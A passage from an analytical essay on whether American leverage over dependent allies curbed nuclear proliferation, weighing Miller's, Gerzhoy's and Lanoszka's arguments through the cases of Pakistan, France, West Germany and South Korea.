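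With few ties to Iran left to cut, the United States turned to military strikes. These destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, which sanctions had not shut down. They also left the IAEA with less information about Iran's uranium than before.

### Pakistan and France

Pakistan is a harder test because it received American aid and wanted more. It began its programme in the early 1970s, before Congress had passed the sanctions laws, so under Miller's theory it might have stopped once Washington punished it, but it continued. The usual explanation is the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which gave Washington much more to lose from a break with Pakistan and made punishment less likely.

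The war explains why Washington stopped pressing, but Pakistan had already held out against the sanctions of 1977 and 1978, before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Pakistan may have wanted the bomb more than it wanted American aid, particularly after India's test in 1974. Miller thinks that a more valuable inducement, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. If so, cutting aid took too little away from Pakistan, which did not yet have what it most wanted from Washington.

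The historian Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, sees Pakistan as one of many exceptions to the policy. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. President Carter used waivers to keep reactor fuel going to India after the 1978 act. Washington also ignored the danger that Iraq's Osirak reactor posed during Iraq's war with Iran. Sarkar argues that so many exceptions made the policy selective in practice, and that officials' intentions are not evidence of its effectiveness.

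Miller replies that enforcement was uneven but increased over time. The United States rarely threatened or imposed sanctions over proliferation before 1964 but did so much more often afterwards, including against allies. He regards the leniency toward Pakistan in the 1980s as a concession made for the sake of the war against the Soviet Union, not as a sign that Washington no longer cared about proliferation.

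Deterrence depends less on Washington's reasons than on what other governments concluded from its conduct. Some could have decided that the United States would not punish an ally with enough strategic value. Yet no firmly aligned state started a nuclear weapons programme in the years when Pakistan was receiving waivers. Perhaps few of them expected to become as useful as Pakistan was in the 1980s. They may also not have been thinking about sanctions at all, in which case the waivers would have made no difference to them.

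France relied on American protection through NATO but still tested a bomb in 1960, which suggests that dependence alone is not enough to stop an ally from going nuclear. Miller argues that France faced no credible threat of American punishment. The Eisenhower administration considered helping France get nuclear weapons. Kennedy at first opposed the French arsenal but later offered missiles for it if France would join the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force. A French government could reasonably conclude that building the bomb would bring American help instead of punishment.

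The French case therefore supports the part of the theory about credibility. It doesn't show how a dependent state responds to a serious threat, because Washington never made one. West Germany in the 1960s is a better case for studying that.

### Other explanations for the decline

Several other changes could have discouraged new programmes in the 1970s. Each would have affected a somewhat different set of states, or started at a different time.

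| Explanation | Who should have held back | From when |
|---|---|---|
| American threat of sanctions | States that depended on the United States | Late 1970s |
| American protection | Allies that trusted it | Whenever they trusted it |
| The NPT | Its parties, whatever their ties with Washington | 1970, or when each joined |
| Limits on nuclear exports | States that needed foreign equipment | Mid-1970s |
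| Cooperation between the superpowers | Allies of both | 1960s |
| Reliance on open markets | Governments that wanted foreign trade and investment | Whenever they chose that strategy |

The relationship between dependence and restraint after 1976 looks similar whether or not Miller adjusts for each country's ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Fuhrmann finds this reassuring but incomplete. The treaty may also have changed the behaviour of countries that had not joined, by making it clearer what states should not do and easier to justify sanctions. Testing this would require comparing the years before and after 1970 as well as those before and after 1976. But the periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap so much that they would be difficult to separate in a statistical model.

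Miller replies by pointing to the years from 1970 to 1976, when the treaty was in force but the new American laws were not. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes in that period. Most of the countries that worried Washington (West Germany, Japan, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and South Africa) did not initially ratify the treaty. This is good evidence that the treaty was not enough at first, but weaker evidence about the 1980s, because a treaty may become more effective as more countries join it.

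Miller adds that the United States helped to create the NPT and pressed others to ratify it, so some of the treaty's effect is also due to American efforts. A book discussed in the roundtable by Amadae, Miller and colleagues similarly credits the whole system of treaties, inspections and institutions, more than any other factor, with keeping the number of nuclear states in single digits. Its author thinks the system could do this because the United States led it and supported it with military force. But American leadership is different from leverage through dependence. A country could join a treaty because it wanted its neighbours to be bound by the same rules, without being moved by fear of losing American aid.

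**Limits on exports.** The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the same years as the sanctions laws, so a government might have given up because nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant rather than because of sanctions. Macdonald raises this problem but notes that some scholars think the group had little effect before the 1990s. Miller asks why export limits would have stopped only countries aligned with the United States, when the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers all belonged to the group.

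One possible answer is that allies bought their nuclear technology openly from Western suppliers, so controls on those suppliers hit them hardest. Iran, Libya and North Korea could turn to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Miller's own evidence shows that the Western supply shrank. Before 1980, seven countries, among them Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil, had obtained enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies. He finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer after that. This is an effective reply to Sarkar, who argues that Washington could not control its allies' exports. But the smaller supply also means that a would-be proliferator in the 1980s faced scarcer technology as well as a greater risk of punishment.

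Civilian nuclear power offers a further check on the theory. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek a bomb, even though they had more of the expertise and material needed to build one. American intelligence detected weapons programmes sooner in these countries, which were also more likely to face American sanctions and had more to lose from them.

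**Cooperation between the superpowers.** Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that Washington and Moscow together enforced nuclear restraint on both friends and enemies. They find that from the mid-1960s the United States opposed every state it suspected of being interested in the bomb or able to build one, including some that never started a programme. The Gilpatric committee had recognised that American efforts could succeed only with Soviet help.

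Soviet restraint would help to explain why so few of Moscow's own allies tried to build a bomb. Soviet cooperation with the United States may have been necessary for American pressure to work, but it cannot easily account for the decline in new programmes after 1976. The cooperation began in the 1960s, yet four states started programmes between 1970 and 1976. And after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no firmly aligned American ally started one.

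In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen offers a rival explanation based on how leaders stay in power. Leaders who rely on exports, foreign investment and economic growth avoid the bomb because it would frighten investors and trading partners. Those who rely instead on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalism have less to lose from isolation and may gain support at home by defying foreigners.

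Solingen's theory is hard to separate from Miller's, because in the Cold War an outward-looking economy usually traded heavily with the United States. Miller's description of the states that still seek the bomb, "insulated, inward-looking regimes", would also fit Solingen's theory. In Miller's theory a state fears what Washington will do, while in Solingen's it fears losing markets and investment more generally, so its leaders might avoid the bomb even if no American law existed.

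South Korea and Taiwan are the most useful cases for comparing the two theories. Both were building export economies when they began their weapons programmes, which counts against Solingen's theory unless their leaders expected to keep the work hidden. Both then backed down under specific American pressure. The timing of the decline also favours Miller, since Solingen's argument doesn't explain why 1976 would be a turning point. But her theory may explain why some governments became so exposed to American pressure, since leaders who stake their careers on exports to America choose a kind of dependence that Washington can later use.

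Sarkar questions whether allies were as dependent as Miller assumes. The United States was losing economic strength in the 1970s and needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage the world economy, so it could not punish them freely. A measure based on trade, aid and troops leaves out this American dependence on allies. Miller answers that Washington still stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes and moved France and West Germany towards stricter export policies. He concedes that it failed to persuade its allies to end civilian reprocessing. These results suggest that leverage was weaker against large, rich allies, and weaker still when Washington asked them to give up plants they could justify as part of their energy policy.

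More statistics on the same few programmes are unlikely to settle these disagreements. Records of what governments expected to happen to them if they continued their programmes would be better evidence. Macdonald criticises Miller's book for providing less evidence of these expectations than of American decisions. Miller agrees, and blames a shortage of declassified documents and the difficulty of working in the relevant languages.

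## West Germany and the threat to withdraw protection

West Germany relied on the United States to deter an attack it could not have resisted alone. It bordered two communist states, the Soviet bloc had stronger ground forces than NATO, and in the early 1960s six American divisions were stationed there. If a threat to withdraw protection can make an ally give up the bomb, it should have worked in West Germany. Gerzhoy, in *How to Manage Saudi Anger at the Iran Nuclear Deal*, argues that it did, and that the United States pressed West Germany by threatening to bring its troops home. Lanoszka thinks these threats did much less and that domestic politics explains why West Germany finally signed the NPT. The American and West German governments have since released letters and records of meetings, so historians can see some of what West German leaders expected the United States to do.

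### The 1954 pledge and the project with France and Italy

In 1954 the Western allies agreed to end their occupation of West Germany and bring it into NATO. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not produce nuclear weapons on its own territory. West Germany could still help an ally build a bomb abroad.

Adenauer saw American troops as the real proof that the United States would defend his country. He therefore worried about the New Look, President Eisenhower's strategy of relying more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive conventional forces. On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report was unsubstantiated, and Eisenhower decided he could not withdraw divisions from Europe, partly because of the effect on Adenauer. But Adenauer wrote to Secretary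 of State John Foster Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in another letter that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defence.

West Germany also joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Lanoszka dates the partnership to 1956 and the start of joint work to December 1957. The three governments kept it quiet, although Adenauer had told a press conference in February 1957 that France and West Germany might produce nuclear weapons together on French soil. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

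Lanoszka argues that fear of abandonment, more than fear of the Soviet Union, drove Adenauer into the project. Relations with Moscow had been improving. The two countries had restored diplomatic relations in 1955, and the Soviet Union had partly demobilised its army. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in autumn 1956, but Adenauer took their use of force as a sign of weakness. The timing fits Lanoszka's explanation well, though he also finds that West German leaders cared about status and did not want to rank below Britain and France in NATO.

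De Gaulle cancelled this project for his own reasons, not because of American coercion. Bonn also had little reason to expect American punishment when it joined. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Eisenhower had no objection to a West German bomb in the 1950s, because he preferred to deal with "one main enemy at a time". This fits Miller's suggestion that Bonn did not foresee American pressure because Washington did not yet have a reputation for enforcing non-proliferation.

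Some scholars doubt that Bonn had much nuclear ambition. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* criticises studies that treat a joint project with allies as evidence that Bonn wanted an independent bomb, or that combine Bonn's intentions in the 1950s with the nuclear industry it had a decade later. It allows only that West Germany may have briefly explored joining the French programme in 1959. Lanoszka accepts that the 1957–58 project was about weapons, but he too thinks that Bonn did not intend to acquire its own arsenal after de Gaulle pulled out. If so, the pressure of the 1960s targeted a possible future programme and Bonn's refusal to rule one out.

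### Kennedy's warnings

President Kennedy was much more worried than Eisenhower about a German bomb. In November 1961 he asked Adenauer whether the 1954 pledge still held. Adenauer said that it did, but only as long as circumstances remained unchanged, and claimed that Dulles had agreed to this condition. The State Department later tried to confirm Adenauer's claim about Dulles but could not.

In September 1962 Kennedy discussed the problem with Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister. According to Thorneycroft's record, as summarised by the Wilson Center, Kennedy said that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". The threat is explicit and is good evidence of what Kennedy was willing to consider, but because he made it to a British minister rather than to the West German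 government, it is weak evidence of what influenced Bonn.

In February 1963 Kai-Uwe von Hassel, Strauss's successor as defence minister, assured Kennedy that West Germany would not go on any nuclear "adventures", alone or with France. Kennedy told senior officials in a memorandum that month, *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler* (1963), that he still doubted Bonn would keep its 1954 pledge. In May his national security adviser ordered the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of nuclear cooperation between France and West Germany. American analysts found no secret programme. An intelligence estimate in June found no sign that Bonn planned an independent nuclear capability, but warned that large power reactors and a plant for separating plutonium would bring West Germany close to having one.

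The Élysée Treaty, which Adenauer and de Gaulle signed on 22 January 1963, had contributed to Kennedy's suspicion of France. It committed their governments to consult each other on foreign policy and defence. De Gaulle had just announced that he would keep Britain out of the European Economic Community, and he wanted Western Europe to depend less on the United States. Bonn sent the diplomat Karl Carstens to Washington in early February, mainly to discuss the American reaction, according to the U.S. Department of State's *January–June 1963*. When the Bundestag, the West German parliament, approved the treaty in May, it added a preamble reaffirming the country's close ties with the United States and its commitment to common defence through NATO.

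The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the United States intervened in West German politics in these months to keep the country on a pro-American course, and that it pressed for Ludwig Erhard to replace Adenauer as chancellor, which happened in October. Lanoszka replies that Adenauer's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), had already promised after the 1961 election that he would step down, so that the smaller Free Democratic Party would join the government. Erhard was also a popular choice because he had managed the country's economic recovery.

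The preamble is hard to credit to either side alone. Many politicians in Adenauer's party valued NATO above any European defence arrangement, so they had reason to add it whether or not Washington asked. In any case, the preamble reaffirmed the alliance but contained nothing about giving up nuclear weapons.

American pressure had a clearer effect on West Germany's decision to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground. The treaty was partly intended to make a West German or Chinese bomb less likely. In August, Adenauer told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that it would be a success for the Soviets, according to the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Airgram A-250 to State Department* (1963). He feared that signing it would amount to recognising East Germany, which Bonn had spent years trying to prevent. West Germany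 signed anyway, which Lanoszka attributes to the alliance. Washington could evidently make Bonn accept a diplomatic loss, but West Germany gave up little in nuclear terms because it had no weapon to test.

### The rise and end of the Multilateral Force

For several years, Washington's main plan for West Germany was to offer it a share in nuclear weapons. Under the Multilateral Force (MLF), NATO members would jointly own a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles, and each ship would have a crew from several countries. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one purpose of the force was to make it harder for the Germans to demand nuclear weapons of their own.

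Bonn supported the MLF because it would tie American nuclear power to the defence of Europe. West German ministers also told Washington that it would strengthen moderate leaders at home, and other politicians hinted that its failure would encourage nationalism. This gave the weaker ally some leverage, because it could use American fears about future German governments to obtain a larger role in NATO. In December 1964 President Johnson told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that if they didn't solve the problem, some German teenager could become a "little Hitler" within three years.

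Few other governments wanted the Multilateral Force (MLF). Britain wanted to keep its own nuclear deterrent, and de Gaulle rejected anything that bound Western Europe more closely to Washington. Several smaller allies thought the military benefit too small for the cost. Poland and East Germany persuaded the Soviet Union to oppose any non-proliferation treaty that would let West Germany share in nuclear weapons. The United States therefore had to choose between the MLF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

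Johnson quietly stopped promoting the MLF around the beginning of 1965, but American officials continued to protect Bonn's option to join such a force later. A declassified American paper at the National Security Archive describes how they discouraged Britain in 1965 from proposing a treaty text that would have outlawed it. According to the paper, this support may explain why consultation with Bonn went well until the autumn of 1966. That autumn Soviet and American negotiators made a breakthrough on the NPT that surprised Bonn. West Germany got a place in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group instead of a share in a fleet. Members could discuss nuclear plans and see more information, but the group did not decide whether to use the weapons.

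Miller thinks the end of the MLF badly weakened American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. This is a problem for Gerzhoy's account of assurance, because Bonn still had American troops and consultation on strategy but apparently also wanted a share in the control of nuclear weapons. Yet West Germany signed the NPT without ever getting that share. Either the Nuclear Planning Group was an adequate substitute, or assurance about nuclear control mattered less to the final decision than Miller suggests.

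### Threats over payments for American troops

The United States tied its troop presence in West Germany to a demand most openly when it wanted money. American soldiers there had to exchange dollars for marks to buy local goods and services. The foreign-exchange cost of the troops rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962, while West German gold reserves grew by about 135 percent. The United States was losing gold and wanted West Germany to "offset" the cost by buying American weapons of equal value. Before the two governments reached an agreement in 1961, Strauss, then still defence minister, had asked for more influence over the use of nuclear weapons on West German territory in return for the purchases.

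In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the United States should be prepared to reduce its forces in Germany quickly. News that his administration was considering withdrawals leaked, and Bonn protested. In October Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the West German defence minister in private that keeping the six US divisions there depended on the payments. The next day he promised in public that the divisions would stay as long as they were needed. McNamara later assured his West German counterpart that he "was making no threats", but said the United States could not accept the loss of gold if the payments stopped.

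Bonn responded with promises that it didn't keep. Erhard pledged a full offset when he visited Johnson in Texas in December 1963. Under the 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of the promised $1.14 billion in the first year, with $687 million expected by December. Erhard's government meanwhile cut taxes and spent more on welfare. He fell from power in 1966, soon after another visit to Johnson, which went badly for him. In 1967 the United States, Britain and West Germany reached a compromise that allowed Washington to withdraw 35,000 military personnel and London 5,000. Bonn agreed to further payments and received more flexibility, including the option to buy American Treasury bonds.

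Lanoszka treats these disputes as evidence that American economic pressure had limited effect. They are at least as much evidence about military pressure, because McNamara and Rusk threatened Bonn with the loss of troops. A large withdrawal would have weakened NATO against the Soviet Union and might have revived West German interest in the bomb, so Bonn could reasonably doubt that Washington would carry one out over late payments.

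Washington might have been more willing to withdraw its troops over a West German bomb than over unpaid bills. Kennedy's remark to Thorneycroft suggests that he at least considered a complete withdrawal in that case, so the failure of threats over payments does not show that a threat against a weapons programme would also have failed. The payment disputes may still have made American assurances less believable. Washington was also threatening to withdraw troops for financial reasons, so West Germany could not guarantee that they would remain by staying non-nuclear.

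The troop withdrawals of 1967 did not prompt a new nuclear weapons project. Lanoszka's theory is about unilateral withdrawals, and Bonn had helped to negotiate these, so the case does not contradict it. The case does suggest that an ally can lose many American troops without seeking nuclear weapons if it has a say in how they leave.

### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In late 1966 the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the Christian Social Union (CSU) and the Social Democrats formed a "grand coalition" under Kurt Georg Kiesinger of the CDU. The coalition never agreed on whether to join the NPT. Strauss, now finance minister and chairman of the CSU, wrote to Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would "fight against" the treaty. Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, came to favour signing. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*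 quotes an American diplomat who wrote in November 1967 that none of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn supported the treaty.

The objections were partly about status. Conservative politicians denounced the treaty as a "superpower diktat" that would leave West Germany permanently below the nuclear states. An American briefing paper of April 1967, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive), traced the reluctance to West Germans' unspoken unwillingness to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while the Soviet Union refused to consider German reunification. It added that Bonn knew the international pressure to sign would be "tremendous".

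West Germany also had a practical objection. Its civilian nuclear industry was one of the most advanced in the world, and officials feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would learn its secrets. The superpowers agreed to let inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, carry out the IAEA's controls, and to limit the treaty's initial term to 25 years. The United States also interpreted the treaty as allowing a future European federation to have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it. Bonn got these concessions by withholding its signature, which fits Miller's suggestion that an ally may use its nuclear options as a bargaining chip.

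According to Lanoszka, Gerzhoy's case depends most on a February 1968 meeting between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, the parliamentary leader of the CDU and CSU, whom Kiesinger had sent as his envoy. The American record has Rostow saying that if West Germany refused to sign and chose to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and face a difficult period in which it "might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy argues that Bonn was then under unsustainable pressure to sign.

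Lanoszka makes several objections. West Germany had already decided against its own nuclear weapons, so Rostow was warning it against something it did not plan to do. Barzel apparently left the warning out of his written summary for Kiesinger, who in any case did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti, two other scholars of the case, find that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over harsher methods.

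The warning's absence from Barzel's summary is not conclusive, because he could have passed it on in person. A bigger problem is that Rostow described what would happen if West Germany both rejected the treaty and built a bomb. He did not say that the United States would withdraw its protection if Bonn merely refused to sign, so his statement is better evidence that Washington was deterring West Germany from building a bomb than that it was compelling Bonn to sign.

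Gerzhoy also points out that Kiesinger became less hostile to the treaty during 1967 and privately told American officials that he would not stand in its way. Gerzhoy attributes this change to heavy American pressure, while Lanoszka suggests that Kiesinger's earlier hostility may have been a bargaining tactic. Rostow's warning can't have caused the change, because the warning came later.

### What Bonn expected to happen if it refused

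The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Two weeks later, Brandt wrote to Kiesinger that the credibility of West Germany's policy of détente with the Soviet bloc depended on joining. In August, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, which hardened conservative opposition to the treaty. Strauss told party colleagues that he was determined to end the CSU's parliamentary partnership with the CDU if the government prepared to sign.

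Kiesinger then asked the Foreign Office what the political consequences would be if West Germany never signed. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament, thought the negative consequences would be "objectively low" and predicted "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, expected a "severe stress test" if West Germany's refusal caused the whole treaty to fail, but he believed the country could get through it as a member of the alliance. Neither man seems to have expected the United States to abandon West Germany.

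Other advisers were much more worried. Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, wrote in mid-1968 that West Germany was not strong enough to resist pressure from both East and West. He was especially concerned about straining relations with the United States, the country's protector. Brandt warned that if West Germany stayed out, nobody would be prepared to defend it.

Each side's forecasts matched its opinion of the treaty. Schnippenkötter and Grewe wanted to keep West Germany out and had reason to play down the consequences, while Brandt and Bahr wanted it to join and had reason to stress them. Kiesinger's statements are harder to explain this way because he never approved the treaty. He said in 1966 that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty, and in 1969 that there was "nothing you can do against a superpower". These remarks support Gerzhoy's view that dependence limited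 Bonn's choices, but they don't show that a particular threat changed Kiesinger's mind, since he made the first more than a year before Rostow spoke to Barzel.

### The signature of 1969

The Social Democrats and the Free Democrats won enough seats in the election of 28 September 1969 to govern without the CDU and CSU. Brandt became chancellor, and West Germany signed the NPT on 28 November. The Bundestag voted on ratification in February 1974, and West Germany completed it in 1975.

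Lanoszka attributes West Germany's signing of the NPT mainly to Brandt's *Ostpolitik*, or eastern policy, which sought better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Soviet bloc would not take this policy seriously unless West Germany accepted Poland's western border, joined the treaty and stopped refusing diplomatic relations with countries that recognised East Germany. Brandt therefore had his own reason to sign, and he no longer needed the support of Strauss's party.

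The timing supports Lanoszka's argument. West Germany depended on American protection about as much in November 1969 as it had a year earlier, but it had a new government. American pressure had also decreased under President Nixon, whose administration generally stood aside. According to one official document, this "absence of pressure" reduced the emotional resistance in Germany.

Dependence could still explain why even the treaty's opponents thought West Germany would have to sign eventually. Lanoszka accepts that fear of isolation from the United States and other allies limited how long Bonn could resist, but he calls the pressure diffuse and denies that it can be traced to specific threats. Gerzhoy could answer that a very dependent ally doesn't need to hear a threat to know what it might lose. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, because the theory no longer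 requires Washington to have threatened anyone.

The records therefore support Lanoszka on when and why West Germany signed. Gerzhoy has a better case on the bomb itself, because Kennedy and Rostow both connected a West German weapon with the end of the alliance, and Bonn had no realistic substitute for American protection. His case would still be stronger if historians could show that Bonn was planning a weapon in the 1960s and dropped the plan after an American warning, but American intelligence found no such plan.

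West Germany also kept the civilian technology that had worried American analysts in 1963. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years West German power reactors could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By the mid-1970s the country could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and it was selling sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil over American objections.

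## South Korea and Taiwan: reactor fuel, loans and repeated inspection

American analysts found suspicious nuclear work in South Korea and Taiwan, whereas they never found a secret bomb programme in West Germany. Washington demanded that the South Korean and Taiwanese governments close particular laboratories and cancel particular contracts. Both governments relied on American protection against communist rivals. They also needed American reactors, fuel and loans, which Washington could threaten to withhold without moving any troops. Declassified telegrams record many of these threats, but it is harder to tell which ones influenced the two governments, because officials who threatened to withhold loans often brought up the alliance as well.

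### The troop cut of 1971 and Park's programme

In August 1969 President Nixon told the South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, that the United States would not reduce its commitments in Asia. South Korea had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and Lanoszka finds that Park's government expected this to keep American troops in Korea at least until that war ended. But in 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions in Korea, about 20,000 of some 60,000 troops, by the middle of 1971. Park called the news a "profound shock". Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse in August 1970 by saying in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years.

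That same month Park's government set up two defence agencies, which considered whether South Korea should develop nuclear weapons. A secret weapons programme, Project 890, followed in 1972. Lanoszka argues that the troop cut prompted the programme. Park had not started a bomb programme after North Korea sent commandos to kill him in January 1968. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea also stayed the same, so he seems to have cared more about the soldiers than the weapons. The timing supports this argument, but direct evidence of Park's reasons is scarce. His papers may not have survived his assassination in 1979, and historians have relied heavily on interviews with former officials.

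According to Yong-Sup Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020), South Korea planned first to get heavy-water reactors from Canada, including a research reactor well suited to making weapon-grade plutonium, and then to buy plutonium-separation technology from the French company Saint-Gobain. The domestic work was modest. A 1978 American intelligence estimate, cited by Lanoszka, described physicists and an explosives technician who had been working on a weapon design since late 1972.

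### How Washington found out

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul had little evidence, but reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, William Burr (2017) traces how this suspicion grew over the following months. By November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had learned that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. They also knew that Seoul was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. That winter a French diplomat confirmed the negotiations to the head of the American arms control agency.

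In December the embassy reported a "strong presumption" that South Korea had begun the first phases of a weapons programme. Early in 1975 the CIA officer Richard Lawless noted that "something is clearly afoot", according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017). Estimates of how long South Korea would need varied widely. Kissinger's staff had thought it could have a weapon by 1980, while a January 1975 study by several intelligence agencies estimated that it could take up to ten years.

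Dependence on foreign technology made Park's programme easier to discover as well as easier to punish. France and Canada were discussing stricter nuclear export rules with Washington at the time, and their diplomats shared what they knew about South Korea's purchases. A country that could build its own reprocessing plant would have left fewer traces.

### The demand to cancel the French plant

In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that it aimed to discourage and block South Korea's development of a nuclear explosive or a missile to carry it. Coe, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, notes that American officials feared Moscow or Beijing would respond to a South Korean bomb by giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, agreed with the aim but advised Washington to be direct and avoid "pussy-footing".

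Before confronting Seoul, the State Department claimed that the nuclear agreement between the two countries gave the United States a veto over reprocessing spent fuel from American-supplied reactors, and Seoul accepted this reading during the summer. Canada negotiated a similar veto for its own reactors. These vetoes would have left the French plant with very little spent fuel that it could lawfully process.

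Canada also pressed Park to ratify the NPT, which South Korea did in April 1975. Canadian diplomats told the Americans that he had agreed largely because Canada made ratification a condition of selling him a power reactor. By their account, much of the pressure came from Canada, whereas Lanoszka credits the United States with forcing Seoul to ratify. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative at the IAEA, said there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if Seoul cancelled its purchase, as long as Saint-Gobain recovered its costs.

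Kissinger hesitated before approving the next step. Some of his officials wondered whether he thought the plan put too much pressure on "an already uncertain ally". Two members of the National Security Council staff warned that stopping the plant would not address South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. Kissinger agreed later that summer, after Congress had made cancelling the plant a condition for loans from the Export-Import Bank, a government bank that lends foreign customers money to buy American goods. South Korea wanted a loan from the bank to build Kori-2, a nuclear power reactor.

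The South Koreans refused at first. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, told Sneider that the plant was only for study and research. Sneider answered that Seoul was risking the Kori-2 loan, and possibly all future American support for its nuclear energy programme. The Korea Times (2008) reports that Washington also offered to let South Korea have the Canadian reactor if it gave up the French plant.

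In October the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that the plant was too small to make bomb material. American officials replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation. The IAEA assumed that a first bomb needed eight kilograms, so this was enough for two. Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating" and that South Korea might have to cancel the plant if the United States insisted. But on 23 October Lho told Sneider that his government had decided it could not.

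On 18 November Philip Habib and Winston Lord, two of Kissinger's senior advisers, sent him a plan for stronger pressure, *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975). They proposed to warn Seoul that if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in Kori-2 credits. The United States would also confirm that it would not allow South Korea to reprocess American-supplied fuel, and would say that future nuclear cooperation was in doubt. Habib and Lord deliberately stopped short of proposing to break existing contracts, including those to supply fuel for Kori-1 and Kori-2, or to threaten "our political and security relationship".

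Sneider wanted to ask Park only to delay the plant for two or three years, while indicating that the United States understood his interest in an eventual nuclear option. Habib and Lord rejected this because it would seem to condone a bomb, and because Park could later use the threat of one to stop American troops from leaving. The State Department's science bureau doubted that Park had firmly decided to build a weapon, and asked how far the United States could legitimately push a member of the NPT to give up a small plant that the treaty allowed.

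On 2 December, while travelling in China with President Ford, Kissinger chose the stronger pressure. American diplomats were to approach the South Korean prime minister first, then Park if necessary. Seoul gave up the plant soon afterwards, probably in early 1976. Lanoszka dates the cancellation to 1975, but it would then have come within a month of Kissinger's decision. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister, Alan MacEachen, that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

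### Which threat moved Seoul?

The evidence for the economic threats is better than the evidence for the military ones.

| Reported threat | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Withdraw $249 million in reactor credits | Habib and Lord's memo of November 1975 |
| Refuse to let South Korea reprocess American fuel | The same memo |
| Cut off all economic assistance and remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea | An undated note by the British ambassador, after talking to Sneider |
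| Review the whole relationship | A 1995 interview about a remark by Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in May 1976 |
| End the security commitment | Later interviews about Kissinger |

*Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* describes American pressure as a threat to break the alliance, especially over Park's nuclear efforts after 1975. Lanoszka has found no document in which an American official clearly makes that threat. He trusts the British note more than the interviews, since the ambassador wrote it at the time. He also thinks such a threat would not have been credible, because ending the alliance would have destabilised the whole region.

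Habib and Lord's memo supports Lanoszka, but the economic and military threats were hard to separate. Habib and Lord also proposed telling Seoul that cancelling the plant was of key importance to the overall relationship. Sneider asked a South Korean official whether his country was ready to risk its political and security partnership with the United States as well as its loans. The United States had withdrawn a third of its troops from South Korea only four years earlier, so Park could infer that such remarks also put American military protection in question.

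Still, the credits were much easier to withdraw than the troops. Congress was already reluctant to approve them, so Kissinger could credibly warn that they would disappear. American reactor makers would lose some business as a result. In the earlier model's terms, p was high for this penalty, though L was smaller than for the loss of an alliance.

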